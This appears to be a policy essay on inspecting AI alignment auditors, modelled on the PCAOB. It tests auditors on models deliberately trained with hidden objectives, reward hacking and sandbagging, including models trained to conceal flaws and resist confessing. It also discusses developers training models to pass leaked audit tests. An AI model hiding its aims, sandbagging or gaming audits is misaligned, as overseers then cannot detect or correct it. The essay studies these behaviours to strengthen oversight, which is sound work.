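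PCAOB inspectors mostly need the auditor's file, but an inspector of alignment audits who wants to rerun tests also needs access to the developer's model and, for some questions, to the model's internal workings. The developer will worry about theft, and often most wants to protect the same information that would reassure an outsider. Brundage and colleagues suggest vetting the people involved, letting them see some material only on the developer's premises, and dividing sensitive information between them. These arrangements limit the damage from a leak but make it harder for any one inspector to see the whole case.

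Accounting researchers can also check audits against restatements, but AI developers have no regular duty to announce that an earlier claim about a model's alignment was false. An incident after release may expose a bad audit, but it may also result from a user misusing the model or from changes the developer made after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each audit to state the conditions under which it stops being valid.

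A national system for reporting incidents, which Raji and colleagues suggest for algorithms, would fill part of this gap. They cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But residents and their families can often see bad care, while users may never learn that a model deceived them.

### Testing auditors on planted flaws

An AI regulator could test auditors on models with known flaws. Researchers can train a model to have a particular flaw, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. The PCAOB can't test financial auditors this way, because nobody could easily plant an error in a large company's accounts.

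Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model an aim based on reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and trained the model to conceal that aim. They asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

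This showed that auditors can sometimes find a concealed aim, but not how often. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent, and all four teams examined the same flaw. Later researchers have used more models and, in some cases, included clean ones:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Planted behaviours | An automated agent found 7 of 10 |
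| Taylor and colleagues, 2025 | 2 flawed, 3 clean | A human team classified 1 of 5 correctly, then 2 of 5 with more powerful methods |
| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | 3 flawed, 2 clean | A human working with an automated agent classified all 5 correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | 56 flawed | An automated agent succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with its best extra tool |

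The first result comes from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The contrast between the next two results is more informative. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. The red team built the models to fool the auditors. It taught the flawed models to imitate a weaker model and gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

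The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, missed one flawed model and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. In the second phase, when they could train the models themselves, they found the flawed model they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor needed at most two hours, but nobody had taught the saboteurs in that study to hide.

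Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of their 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They counted an attempt as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. This is a sensible way to compare tools, but a regulator shouldn't use it to license auditors, because an auditor who names ten possible flaws hasn't told the developer which one to fix. The set also included no clean models, so the score doesn't count false alarms.

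An exam score would show only that the agent missed a flaw, but for some failures an inspector could learn why from the file. One planted behaviour made a model more excitable as a conversation went on. Summaries of the model's conversations described this directly, but agents that read them took it for flattery. The file would show that the agents had the evidence and misread it.

### What 20 tests can show

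Suppose a regulator gives an auditor 20 models, each with a different planted flaw, and the auditor finds 14. The score is 70 per cent. A rough margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points either way. This shortcut is unreliable for small samples, so the table gives exact 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Flaws found out of 20 | Score | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
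| 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 14 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

Twenty tests are enough to identify a very poor auditor but not to rank competent ones. If one auditor finds 14 flaws and another finds 18, a gap at least that large would occur almost one time in four even if they were equally good. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an auditor who finds 70 per cent of flaws in the long run from one who finds 90 per cent, the regulator would need to give each about 60 tests.

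A pass mark would also misclassify some auditors. If the regulator required 14 out of 20, an auditor who finds 80 per cent of flaws in the long run would fail about 9 per cent of the time, and one who finds 60 per cent would pass about 25 per cent of the time. The regulator could reasonably respond to a low score with more tests or a closer look at the auditor's files, but not with a ban based on the score alone.

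These figures assume that all 20 models have flaws. An auditor who knew that could call every model dangerous and always be right, so the regulator should include clean models. If it uses ten of each, it has only ten models from which to estimate how often the auditor misses flaws and ten to estimate how often the auditor raises false alarms. An auditor who finds seven of ten flaws could have a true detection rate between 35 and 93 per cent, and one who raises no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 31 per cent.

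An auditor's score also depends on which flaws it is tested on, so two auditors with the same score on different sets of flaws may not be equally good. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent limited to ordinary chat detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

### Why a planted flaw may not resemble a natural one

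Researchers usually plant a flaw with short, narrow extra training, whereas a natural flaw may develop gradually as a by-product of the model's other training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model. So their planted flaws may be easier to find than a natural flaw spread through the whole model.

They also found that the training method strongly affects the result. Across all their tools, the agent succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaw from documents describing it and then had a milder form of training against confessing. It succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had stronger training against confessing. The same agent would be expected to score 44 per cent on an exam with 15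 models of the easy kind and five of the hard kind, but 29 per cent if the regulator reversed those numbers.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) isolates this problem with harmless quirks. The researchers trained models to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, prefer Italian food or habitually mention submarines, and they trained each quirk in seven ways. The training method strongly affected how easily researchers could read a quirk from a model's internal workings.

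Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that decide whether to buy a car by following a hidden rule. Training had taught the models to answer only yes or no. When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reasons, which a real assistant would rarely do. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a different method that left them closer to normal.

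A flaw can be harder to find in a damaged model. One tool Wang and colleagues tested, the logit lens, reads a model's provisional guesses at the next word from its inner layers. It improved most at finding the hidden rule in the models that regained the most general ability. Taylor and colleagues add that deliberately hidden flaws may be harder to detect than accidental ones. Scores on planted flaws could therefore overstate or understate how well an auditor would do on real models.

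A regulator could reduce the problem by planting flaws in several ways and rejecting test models that no longer behave normally. Wang and colleagues also suggest blending a flawed model with the original, which keeps much of the planted behaviour while restoring ordinary abilities. The regulator could add old models whose real flaws came to light after release, if developers had saved those models. But flaws that people have already found may be easier to find than those that remain undiscovered.

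### Would inspection make auditors defensive?

Auditors who expect an inspection might run thousands of easy tests and write long memos instead of looking for unusual problems. Raji and colleagues note that overly detailed standards can encourage a box-ticking "compliance mentality". Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will aim for whatever the regulator measures.

Planted flaws address this problem better than financial auditing has, because an auditor can't pass with paperwork. The regulator could also disguise some test models as ordinary commissions, so that auditors wouldn't know when to make a special effort. But if it punished only missed flaws, auditors might protect themselves by calling any odd model dangerous, as Taylor and colleagues' team did without any threat of punishment. The regulator would therefore have to penalise false alarms too, and it would still need to read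 audit files to see whether auditors looked for problems that nobody had planted.

### What a leak would give away

When KPMG obtained the PCAOB's inspection lists, its partners could still revise the audit files. An AI regulator could prevent such revisions by requiring the auditor to submit a digital fingerprint of the file at signing. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file, so a stolen list of upcoming inspections would be of little use.

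A leak of the tests would do more harm. Auditors could learn the answers, and developers could train their models to behave well on the auditors' prompts. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest hiding distinctive text in that material so that investigators can later check whether a model was trained on it. The safest protection is to replace the models with planted flaws regularly, since human auditors can't retake a test once they know the flaw. That makes the exam more expensive, and published collections such as AuditBench would be suitable only for practice.

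### Capture by the industry

Few people know how to audit a frontier model, and many of them work for developers or hope to. Developers also do much of the research on planted flaws. Anthropic employees helped build AuditBench, and Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit process with an Anthropic researcher as the auditor. This research is useful, but a regulator that took its tests for auditors from developers would let the audited companies decide what counts as a good audit.

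Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both AI and auditing significant representation on the regulator's board, fund it from several sources, and require waiting periods between jobs in industry and auditing. Long waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of inspectors. The regulator could instead let developers' staff advise on technical questions, but build its own planted models and keep the answers secret. It could also publish old exams so that outside researchers can check whether they were too easy.

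### Political control

An AI regulator's budget could swing as sharply as the PCAOB's has. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's budget rose by roughly 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, before the 2026 cut. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the AI regulator's board members. That would protect the regulator from any one administration, but Congress seems unlikely to let foreign governments help choose the board of a body that can fine American companies.

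Others think a regulator with such powers needs more political control. A former PCAOB board member wants the SEC to absorb the PCAOB within three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*. She argues this would bring audit oversight under congressional appropriations and the ordinary rules for government agencies.

An AI regulator couldn't escape this dispute, but it could make political changes easier to see. If it gave inspectors some of the same secret files and planted models every year, it could check whether their standards had fallen. A new administration could stop the checks, but it would have to do so openly if the law required the regulator to report the results every year.

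### Whether punishment would drive auditors away

The most serious objection for now is that there are too few auditors to risk losing any. A developer that lost its auditor might have only a handful of others to choose from. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than developers, while the possible losses from a failed AI system are enormous. An auditor might therefore sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous models, which most need an outside check. Raji and colleagues prefer professional accreditation to state licences partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors.

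The regulator can inspect judgments before it starts to punish them. From the beginning, it could penalize forged records, hidden runs and undisclosed conflicts of interest, because an honest auditor can avoid these even before the standards are settled. It could use poor but honest judgments to train auditors and write public guidance. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited "safe harbor" from lawsuits for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They insist on conditions so that people harmed by an AI system still have someone to sue.

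During a grace period, a careless auditor's clean report may be worse than no report, because it gives a developer a reason to release a dangerous model. Leniency can also last, as it did in accounting, where for a quarter of a century peer reviews rarely led to punishment. To prevent this, the law could set in advance when penalties for unreasonable judgments begin, for instance once separate panels reach the same verdict on nine out of ten files in a test set where half the files have serious faults.
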